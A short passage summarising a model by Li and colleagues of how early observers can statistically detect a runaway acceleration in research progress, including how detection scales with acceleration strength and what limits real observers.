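An observer can detect a runaway while most of the time is still left if progress comes in many small gains, but almost too late for the evidence to be useful if it comes in a few large jumps. With small gains, the number of ideas needed to detect an acceleration is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of its strength, so an acceleration one-eighth as strong takes four times as many ideas to detect.

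Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts. Real observers would have less information, because they see manuscripts, experiments and model releases instead of a complete record of useful ideas. They also don't know the starting rate, and that uncertainty by itself would probably raise the number of ideas needed by about 60%. If they also don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of ideas is enough to detect every possible runaway, because the weakest ones look almost exactly like steady growth.
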